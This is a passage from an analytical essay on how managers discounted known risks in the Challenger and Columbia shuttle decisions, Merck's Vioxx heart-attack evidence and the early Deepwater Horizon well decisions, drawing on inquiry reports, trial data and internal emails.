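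In January 1985, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely. Marshall's 18-page briefing on the subject had been cut to one page by the time it reached headquarters, and that page left out temperature. Thiokol then squeezed a piece of O-ring between two metal plates and moved the plates apart at about the speed the joint opened. At 100°F, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

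### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida to fall as low as 18°F overnight. Ebeling called the seal engineers together, and they agreed that such cold was far outside their experience. The Commission used testimony from nearly everyone involved to reconstruct what happened next.

Thiokol and Marshall first spoke at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

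The main call began at 8:45 pm, with the engineers' charts arriving by fax. Boisjoly argued that cold could make the rings seal too late. The secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, before the joint had opened very far. A cold ring would be hard and slow to fill the gap, more like a brick than a sponge. If the primary ring moved too late, the secondary might not be able to seal either. The main evidence was the black grease from the flight at 53°F.

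Someone on the call objected that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and the blow-by on the cold one was much worse. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data on the rubber since October.

Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Mulloy turned to Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

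Mulloy disputed the conclusion. He thought the data did not change NASA's reasoning since 1982 that the primary ring would hold alone. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the evening before a launch. By one account, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that he was questioning whether a 53-degree limit made sense. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

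At about 10:30 pm Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, and Thiokol took thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. The managers discussed the ring that had sealed with a large piece cut out of it. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed the photographs of the grease again, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

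Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, meanwhile kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said the motor was supposed to be qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine", because even hours at 100 below zero would cool that much propellant by only a few degrees.

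Thiokol came back on the line at 11 pm. Kilminster said the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended launching. He said the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as it ever had and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary didn't. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that threatened the recovery of the boosters. They did not mention the rings, an issue Mulloy considered settled at his level. In the morning, before *Challenger* took off at 11:38 am, an inspection team measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster. The team did not report it because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

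### The reversed burden of proof

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had to convince NASA that they weren't. Lund told the Commission that he noticed the change only several days later: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Since nobody could prove that the motor would fail, he dropped his objection.

Neither Boisjoly nor any other engineer could have proved that a cold joint must leak. As Feynman pointed out at the hearings, five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held. The same evidence could justify a delay or a launch, depending on which side had to prove its case. Frances Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide harmed babies, but she did not need any, because Merrell had to show that it was safe.

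The same thing happened the next morning with another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell worried that ice from the launch tower might hit the shuttle's heat tiles, and one of its vice presidents told the mission managers that the company could not assure them it was safe to fly. The managers did not treat this as an objection. Ice played no part in the accident. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it thought NASA again seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

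### How strong was the evidence?

Some evidence supported Mulloy's position. Thiokol had fired three test motors at between 40 and 49°F without damaging the rings, and in two laboratory tests at 30°F a ring had sealed before the joint would have opened. But the motors had lain on their sides, and technicians had smoothed out the putty by hand. The laboratory tests used a full-size ring and groove in a rig, so the joint did not flex. McDonald later said the case against launching was "not totally conclusive", but that there were signs of things "going in the wrong direction".

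The flight record was more alarming than anybody on the call realised. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F with no clear pattern. When the Commission included the flights with no damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage in a field joint, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above.

One of the 20 warm flights lost its boosters at sea, leaving 23 flights, warm and cold, that could be inspected. Seven had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is roughly 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after the data were seen. Higher leak-test pressure in the field joints might also explain the damage, since NASA had raised it before all four cold flights. But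 the pattern remains among the 15 flights with the higher pressure. All four cold ones had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 90.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did this properly in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

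where p is the probability that a joint suffers damage, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the record. The fitted b was negative, so colder joints were more likely to suffer. At 31°F, the Commission's figure for the launch, the model predicted damage in about five of the six field joints. Most damaged rings still seal, so they also estimated how often damage would lead to a fatal leak. They put the probability of catastrophe at 31°F at 13 per cent or more, and at 60°F at about 2 per cent.

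The 13 per cent estimate is extrapolated from 23 flights, none of them within 22 degrees of 31°F, and a fitted curve can be badly wrong that far from the data. The joint that failed may also have been colder than 31°F. The U.S. House of Representatives (1986) reported a later calculation by Thiokol that put it at 16°F, because supercold fuel in the neighbouring tank had drawn heat from it. But even a much lower risk would have been a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

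Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right answer the night before the launch but presented it badly. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and Tufte drew one that made the danger look obvious. Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte's chart used temperatures the engineers did not have and mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also objected that it combined all kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers were worried about blow-by in particular.

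Boisjoly and his colleagues make the stronger case about that evening. They had only a few hours and incomplete records, but they had a sound physical reason to expect trouble. Tufte's criticism applies better to the preceding year. The Commission likewise found that a careful analysis would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. A better chart might not have changed the decision anyway. It would have shown that cold made damage likely, but Mulloy could have accepted that and still insisted that damaged rings seal.

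### An honest mistake or a calculated gamble?

The teleconference seems to show that managers understood the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. Sociologists call this the *amoral calculator* account, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule because they calculate that they have more to gain than to lose. If this account is right, *Challenger* was an accepted risk.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents and came to a different conclusion. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of the same name, says she saw the launch as a mistake by people who were following their organisation's norms and did not knowingly gamble with lives. On her account, they discounted the risk through a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*, a phrase critics have since applied to AI companies. Each time a ring suffered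 more damage than expected and the shuttle came home, engineers and managers found a technical reason why that much damage was tolerable, and this became the standard for the next flight. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and something went wrong on every mission, so one more anomaly did not look like a danger signal.

Some good evidence supports the amoral calculator explanation. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The consultancy Aerossurance notes that others have suspected them of worrying about a bid for a new booster contract. It also says nobody ever proved the rumour of pressure to launch before the president's State of the Union address. Lund had Boisjoly's letter about loss of life, and changed his mind in half an hour without any new flight data.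 NASA papers also used phrases like "accept risk", but this usually meant that someone had analysed a problem and thought the shuttle could fly safely with it.

The behaviour of Marshall's managers is harder to explain as a deliberate gamble. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself, and he refused to close the problem when he learned that Thiokol wanted it closed. Hardy said in front of everyone that he would not overrule the contractor. People who know they are taking a deadly risk do not usually give somebody else a veto. It would also have been a very bad gamble. At the early evening call Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, and even a manager who cared only about his career would have preferred that to a 13 per cent chance of killing a crew, including a schoolteacher, on live television. A strict 53-degree limit could have meant a longer wait, which Mulloy clearly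 minded, but launching would still have made sense to him only if he thought the danger was tiny.

NASA's management apparently believed the shuttle was safe, and put the chance of losing one at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman asked working engineers, and most of their estimates were between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. He suspected that the official figure was partly for show. Jones argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that managers could believe it because of a decision made during the Apollo moon programme. NASA's risk estimates were then so high that management stopped producing them, to avoid alarming the public, and the shuttle's designers later took on large risks that nobody had measured. Managers who inherit this arrangement can sincerely say they see no great danger, even though they don't see it because someone earlier chose not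 to measure it.

Discounted risk fits most of the evidence, although almost all the testimony about what people believed came from those with strong reasons to present themselves as mistaken. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Thiokol's four managers come closest to accepted risk, because they had heard their engineers' fears directly and had a customer to please. But Lund's explanation, that he had slipped into looking for proof of failure, is believable because Boisjoly independently described the meeting the same way.

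Vaughan's account is too generous in one respect. According to Psych Safety's summary, she found that no rules were broken. But Marshall broke NASA's reporting rules when it kept the launch constraint to itself, and the Commission was troubled by its habit of handling serious problems internally. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is much better than the evidence that they did.

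The answer also depends on whom we count as the decision-makers. Moore and Aldrich had the final say, and neither knew that Thiokol had objected, so for them the danger of the cold was undetected. But Moore's headquarters had received a detailed briefing on erosion in August 1985, which the Commission thought should have led to a fix before the next flight. Mulloy, Reinartz and Thiokol's managers had the evidence and could each have stopped the launch, so discounted risk is the better label.

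### Columbia and the harmless foam

A layer of foam insulated the shuttle's large external tank, which held supercold fuel. Pieces of foam came off during launch and hit the orbiter, which the original design rules did not allow. The heat tiles usually came back dented, technicians repaired them, and over the years NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. The worst pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front of the tank that was shaped by hand. Spaceflight Now reproduces the official finding that the left ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 missions with usable pictures, and NASA had known about only some of those seven.

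In October 2002 a piece of the ramp struck and dented one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. Managers assigned the tank project to find the cause but did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to deal with it more formally before flying again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) linked the schedule to the decision to keep flying. NASA wanted to complete Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time, and grounding the fleet would have made that impossible.

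*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece the size of a small suitcase broke off the ramp and hit the shuttle's left wing. Analysts found the strike on film the next day and sent the clips around NASA and its contractors, but the footage did not show what the strike had done to the wing.

Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. It was designed for small debris such as ice, and its makers had tested it against pieces of up to about 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times bigger. Crater predicted that the foam would go through the tiles. Because the model tended to exaggerate damage from small debris, the engineers concluded that the real damage would be less severe, but they had no good reason to think it would also exaggerate so far outside its tested range. Unlike de Havilland, whose fatigue test had been reassuring, they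 had an alarming result and explained it away.

Other engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now's text of the investigation lists three separate requests and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, stopped the approach to the military after finding no one with a formal requirement for the pictures. Engineers once again had to prove that something was wrong, but they needed the pictures to do so. *Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February as hot air entered the wing.

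Many people at NASA still could not believe that foam had caused the Columbia accident. To settle the question, the investigators ran a test in July 2003 that NASA could have run at any point in the previous twenty years. They used a gas gun to fire a block of foam weighing less than two pounds at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing, at about 500 miles an hour. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

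This was another discounted risk. The managers knew about the strike and judged it harmless, as they had judged earlier ones. The Board also found a belief that nothing could be done even if the wing was damaged, which would have given even worried people little reason to ask for pictures. That belief was probably wrong too. The Board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage soon enough, it might have been able to launch *Atlantis* early to rescue the crew, or have had astronauts attempt a makeshift repair.

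### Why the reforms after Challenger did not prevent it

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint, moved commercial satellites to other rockets to ease the launch schedule, and created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. The new joint worked, and no shuttle booster failed again.

That success may be part of the explanation. NASA removed one hazard but kept the way of thinking that had made it look tolerable. The Board said decisions about foam had followed the same path as those about the O-rings. It also criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of testing to find out why parts weren't working as designed. The new safety office still depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money, so it never became fully independent and had difficulty challenging the programme.

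Better reporting could not have been enough, because a warning does little good if everyone who receives it explains it away in the same way. *Challenger*'s most senior managers never heard about Thiokol's objections, so it made sense to get bad news to the top. But the people in charge of *Columbia*'s mission heard about the foam within days, and they already believed that foam was harmless.

As with Challenger, NASA was under pressure to fly. The Board doubted that Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to operate the shuttle as safely as possible, and the deadline for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, made delays harder to accept. The Board called the management of the programme "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

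These conclusions closely resemble Vaughan's, but they don't independently confirm her theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The events are still strikingly similar, and the Board could check her theory with a much larger staff and its own documents. The comparison can't show how often NASA accepted an anomaly and turned out to be right, since those cases had no board of inquiry.

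The Board did not trust NASA to stay careful and, as Warwick reports for Flightglobal, thought the shuttle could not fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. It wanted an engineering authority outside the programme to set technical standards and decide on waivers, so that managers with a launch date to meet could no longer exempt themselves from their own rules. NASA promised to comply with everything the Board required before the next flight. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, this promise did harm because NASA could not then admit to falling short, and mandatory requirements became "goals".

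When *Discovery* launched in July 2005, its redesigned tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. NASA grounded the fleet again the next day and did not launch another shuttle for nearly a year.

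## Vioxx: a trial result with a convenient explanation

NASA's managers found a new reason to keep flying after each damaged seal, but Merck, the American company that made the painkiller Vioxx, relied mainly on one explanation for more than four years. In March 2000 a large trial showed that patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said had prevented heart attacks. It kept selling Vioxx until 30 September 2004, by which time about 80 million people had taken it.

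### Why Vioxx might cause clots

Merck developed Vioxx, also called rofecoxib, as a painkiller that would spare the stomach. Older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, while Vioxx blocks only COX-2. COX-2 appears in inflamed tissue and produces pain and swelling. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, stick together, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that such damage killed 16,500 Americans a year.

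There were two reasons to expect more clots with Vioxx than with an older painkiller. The older drugs make platelets less sticky, roughly as aspirin does, and Vioxx doesn't. If that were the only difference, Vioxx would be no worse for the heart than taking nothing. But researchers also knew that Vioxx reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and stops platelets clumping. A drug that did this without making platelets less sticky might itself cause heart attacks.

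### The VIGOR trial

The trial of 2000 was called VIGOR, for Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research. Its investigators enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in 22 countries and randomly assigned them to take either 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. The investigators left out people who were taking aspirin or had recently had a heart attack. They followed the typical patient for nine months.

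Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, as Merck had hoped. Ulcers, bleeds and similar problems affected 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. If the two drugs carried the same risk of heart attack, a difference that large would occur in only about 1 trial in 650. Deaths from heart disease were about equally common in the two groups.

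Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction in heart attacks among the naproxen patients. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues later complained in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) that Bombardier's paper did not discuss the possibility that Vioxx had raised the risk.

### Did Vioxx cause heart attacks, or did naproxen prevent them?

Merck had some good arguments for the naproxen explanation. Naproxen acts on platelets, and before seeing any results, the investigators had arranged for independent committees to check every heart problem because they suspected that the older type of drug might prevent some clots. Earlier trials also gave Merck some support. When Jüni and colleagues later sorted the trials by comparison drug, patients on Vioxx had 2.9 times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, 1.6 times as many as those on other painkillers, and about the same number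 as those on a placebo. That is the pattern to expect if naproxen protects the heart. But the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that Vioxx could have tripled the risk undetected.

The main problem with the explanation was that, for Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. That figure is very uncertain because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, but even the most favourable end of the statistical range is about 40 per cent. Jüni and colleagues combined eleven studies of ordinary patients and found that naproxen prevented about 14 per cent. Allowing for that much protection, Vioxx still quadrupled the risk in VIGOR. Most of those studies came out after 2000, so Merck could not have made this calculation at first. Three studies published in 2002 seemed to support Merck, but it had paid for two of them, and the studies it funded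 generally found more protection than the rest.

A third group of patients, given a placebo, would have largely settled the question. The placebo group would have had about as many heart attacks as the Vioxx group if naproxen prevented them, and fewer if Vioxx caused them. But leaving people with rheumatoid arthritis on a placebo for a year would have been cruel, so a long placebo trial had to use people who did not need a painkiller.

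### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck was already running trials like that to find out whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew about these trials. Kronmal had seen the documents while working for a lawyer who was suing Merck, but many of the figures are Merck's own.

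In April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the deaths from two of the trials, which together had about 1,070 patients on Vioxx and 1,080 on a placebo. The count included deaths among patients who had stopped taking their pills. Three months later Merck sent the Food and Drug Administration a different count, which left out most deaths that occurred long after a patient had stopped.

| Count | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Odds of so uneven a split by chance |
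|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 | 12 | about 1 in 600 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 | about 1 in 10 |

Counting only deaths among patients still on a drug can be reasonable, because someone who stopped a year ago probably did not die of it. But if a drug makes people ill and they stop taking it before they die, this method misses those deaths. The choice of method also does not fully explain Merck's confidence. Slides for an internal meeting in November 2001 showed that, even by this count, patients on Vioxx in three Alzheimer's trials had died 2.4 times as often as those on a placebo.

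The FDA noticed an excess of deaths even in the figures it had, and in December 2001 it asked whether it was ethical to continue the one trial still running. Merck replied that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The company also said that the trial had no independent safety board and that it had not told the ethics committees about the deaths, because it saw no safety problem. The trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group.

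These deaths are weaker evidence about heart attacks than they first appear. By Psaty and Kronmal's final count, only about half of the extra deaths came from heart disease, and it isn't clear why Vioxx would have caused the others. But naproxen could not explain any of them, because the comparison group was not assigned naproxen.

### What Merck told doctors

In February 2001 a committee of FDA advisers said that doctors should hear about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day Merck sent its sales staff a bulletin telling them not to bring up the trial. The memo *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) describes this and other instructions found in more than 20,000 pages of company documents. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote it for his party's members on a House committee, and he had no comparable documents from other drug companies.

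Sales staff were supposed to show a "Cardiovascular Card" to doctors who asked about heart risk. Its figures suggested that patients on Vioxx were one-eighth as likely to die of heart attacks and strokes as patients on older painkillers. The card left out VIGOR and pooled trials from before the drug's approval, in which few patients had taken a high dose for long. An FDA reviewer told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such a comparison.

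Merck and the FDA negotiated over the drug's label until April 2002, more than a year after the committee's advice. The new label mentioned the heart attacks in VIGOR but described their significance as "unknown", and Merck told its sales staff to emphasise that word. Unlike thalidomide in America, Vioxx was already on sale, so Merck could keep selling it while the risk was in doubt. Sales of the drug reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

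### The withdrawal, and when the risk was clear

Merck designed the APPROVe trial to test whether Vioxx stopped polyps from growing back in the colon. About 2,600 people took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5 per cent of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 per cent of those on the placebo. The trial's independent safety board recommended stopping it, according to *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Topol, a cardiologist who had urged caution about Vioxx since 2001, thought the trial revealed the danger only by luck, because it wasn't designed to look for one.

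Jüni and colleagues argued that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. They pooled the trials in the order their data became available. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of the others. Later trials barely changed that figure. But 24 of the 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the pooled result largely repeats the one already in dispute. The case for withdrawal in 2000 depended on whether naproxen could be protective enough to explain VIGOR's result, which nobody knew at the time.

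Placebo trials avoid this problem. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* describes an analysis of deaths and clot-related events, counted together, across all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials. By December 2000, the risk with Vioxx was 2.2 times the risk with a placebo. It was 35 per cent higher than with a placebo by June 2001, 39 per cent by April 2002 and 43 per cent by the withdrawal. Chance probably inflated the first figure, but the risk remained higher with Vioxx at each later date.

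Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, asked whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger. They compared patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use some months earlier, and found a clear signal within two years of the launch. This method can exaggerate the risk of a new drug, because more people take it each month whether or not it harms them. When the researchers compared patients who fell ill with similar patients who had not, the signal took three years to appear.

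When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Jüni and colleagues disputed this because they had found a similar excess in trials shorter than six months, though that finding was based on few heart attacks. Merck has continued to defend its conduct, and Heinley (2006), writing on the company's behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of impropriety "simply false".

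Estimates of the harm differ widely. Waxman cites a 2005 study by David Graham of the FDA and colleagues, which estimated that Vioxx caused serious heart disease in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans. Pharmacies had filled a little over 100 million American prescriptions. If each lasted a month, that works out to about 10 to 17 extra cases for every 1,000 people taking the drug for a year. VIGOR had about 6 extra heart attacks per 1,000, at a double dose. The higher rate is plausible because the trials left out many people with heart problems, and doctors prescribed Vioxx to plenty of them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million, but they get this by applying the extra risk in APPROVe to all 80 million users. That figure is probably much too high, because many of those people must have taken Vioxx for only a few weeks.

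### The missing heart attacks and the emails

The published VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The journal's editors learned of the three in 2001 but assumed that the authors had heard about them too late to include them. They changed their minds after seeing a memo from the Vioxx lawsuits. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) wrote that at least two of the VIGOR authors had known of the three cases more than four months before publication. Somebody had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

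Adding the three cases raises the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5, but it does more to weaken Bombardier and colleagues' claim that the difference was significant only because of a small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. That claim implied that Vioxx was fine for everyone else. All three missing patients were outside the small group, and including them changes the count there from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The difference is still just short of statistical significance, but it is much less reassuring.

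California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* summarises company emails that reached the *Wall Street Journal*, which are the best evidence of what people at Merck privately believed. In 1997 a Merck official, Briggs Morrison, worried that a trial in which nobody on Vioxx took aspirin would show more clots and "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, another official, proposed leaving out people at high risk of heart disease so that the difference "would not be evident". When the VIGOR results came in, Edward Scolnick, the head of research, wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there" and were "mechanism-based". A month later Merck announced that Vioxx had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". A training document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" listed doctors' awkward questions with the answer "DODGE!" Merck's lawyer denied that the company had trained its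 staff to avoid questions.

The emails do not clearly show that Merck knew Vioxx was dangerous. Morrison was comparing Vioxx with aspirin, which prevents clots, so he could have had the same worry while believing Vioxx was harmless. His worry even suggests that Merck did not invent the naproxen explanation after seeing the trial result. Scolnick's "mechanism-based" could mean that Vioxx caused clots or only that it failed to prevent them. But he plainly thought the drug's chemistry was responsible in some way, and Merck gave doctors little hint of that in its public statements.

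### What Merck admitted

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 lawsuits, according to the Associated Press's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation* (2011). Merck's general counsel pointed out that the company had won most of the cases that went to trial, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck's Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation*.

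In December 2011, Merck pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Pleads Guilty to Misbranding Vioxx* (2011). The fine was about $322 million. People sometimes cite the plea as proof that Merck hid the heart risk, but the plea did not concern that risk. Merck paid another $628 million in a civil settlement, which did cover allegations that it had made false statements about heart safety. But Merck said that this settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, as Fox Business' *Merck to Pay $950 Million to Settle Vioxx Probe* reports.

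### A sincere belief or a pretended one?

The risk was probably undetected when Vioxx went on sale in May 1999. Merck had theoretical reasons to worry, as Frances Kelsey did about thalidomide and pregnancy, but no specific evidence that the drug caused heart attacks. It had that evidence from March 2000. Its managers then discounted the risk if they really thought naproxen explained the VIGOR result, and accepted it if they only said so.

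Merck's secrecy doesn't show whether it believed its own explanation. A company that knew its drug was killing people would hide the evidence, but so might one that thought the result would mislead doctors. The profit motive doesn't settle the question either, because people with a lot of money at stake are good at convincing themselves. Merck was notably uneven in how it judged evidence. It gave doctors a comparison from small, short trials that happened to favour Vioxx, and dismissed as chance a difference in deaths that its own statistician had found to be highly significant. People who want something to be true treat evidence this way, but so do people who are pretending to believe it.

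The strongest sign that Merck was sincere is that it kept running long placebo-controlled trials. Managers who were sure that Vioxx caused heart attacks would have had good reason to avoid a three-year trial with an independent safety board, which was likely to expose them. Merck also withdrew the drug quickly after hearing from the board.

Discounted risk therefore seems the best label for 2000 and most of 2001. It is harder to defend after the November 2001 meeting, when Merck's own figures showed more deaths with Vioxx than with a placebo. After that, a manager could sincerely discount the risk only by avoiding thinking hard about those figures, and the law sometimes treats deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge. Beliefs within Merck may also have differed, and Scolnick may have accepted a risk that the sales managers honestly dismissed.

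Accepting the risk could have been defensible in itself. In VIGOR, 21 fewer patients had a serious complication such as a perforated ulcer or major bleed on Vioxx than on naproxen, but there were 16 more heart attacks. Someone with a bad stomach and a healthy heart might sensibly have chosen Vioxx, but only if their doctor knew about this trade-off.

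## Deepwater Horizon: many small risks and a misread test

BP and its contractors took a series of risks over several weeks on the oil rig *Deepwater Horizon*. They then ran a three-hour test that showed the well was leaking and, like Merck, explained away the bad result. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on the evening of 20 April 2010. Eleven men died, and oil poured from the Macondo well for 87 days.

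BP designed the well and made the main decisions about it, Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, recounted the events in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of its 2011 report. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana later heard the lawsuits without a jury. In his ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Phase One Trial* (2014), he had to determine BP's state of mind.

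### How engineers seal an offshore well

Oil and gas lie in porous rock under high pressure, and a well gives them a path to the surface. During drilling, the crew holds them back by filling the hole with a dense fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well, which drillers call a kick. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away.

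The crew also lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing. They pump cement down the casing and up into the gap between steel and rock, where it should harden and keep the oil out. The last defence is the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. Some close around the drill pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, has blades that cut through the pipe and seal the well completely. The crew can close the ram from the rig, and an automatic "deadman" system should close it if the rig loses contact with the seabed.

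By the middle of April the *Deepwater Horizon* had finished drilling and was preparing to leave so a cheaper rig could finish the well later. First the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter. While they did so, the blowout preventer would be open and only the cement at the bottom would hold back the oil.

### The decisions before 20 April

In early April the drilling mud cracked the rock and leaked into it. BP patched the cracks, then drilled another 100 feet to get through the whole reservoir, with almost no margin between mud that was too light and mud that was too heavy. A government expert called the extra drilling one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. Judge Barbier agreed that it was dangerous and thought BP did it for profit. BP was $60 million over budget and 54 days late, and each extra day cost about $1 million.

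BP had taken a similar risk on the same well in October 2009 without a disaster. It drilled 100 feet with no margin after acknowledging that this might set off a "potentially uncontrollable well control event". After another kick in March, one of its geologists complained of a "we can get away with this" attitude, which sounds much like the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

For the final casing, BP then had to choose between a "long string", which is one continuous pipe from the seabed to the bottom of the well, and a "liner", a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing above. The long string was cheaper at first but harder to cement. Early computer models suggested that it could not be cemented reliably, but after BP's own cement expert corrected some of the inputs, the models suggested that it could.

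The next argument was about centralisers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing leans to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and leaves mud in the narrower one, where gas can later get through. BP had six centralisers of the type it preferred. Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran simulations showing that the well needed more, and BP had 15 others flown to the rig. John Guide, who managed the well from shore, objected that the extra ones could come loose and jam the casing, and that fitting them would take ten hours, so they were not used. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote to a colleague: "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine".

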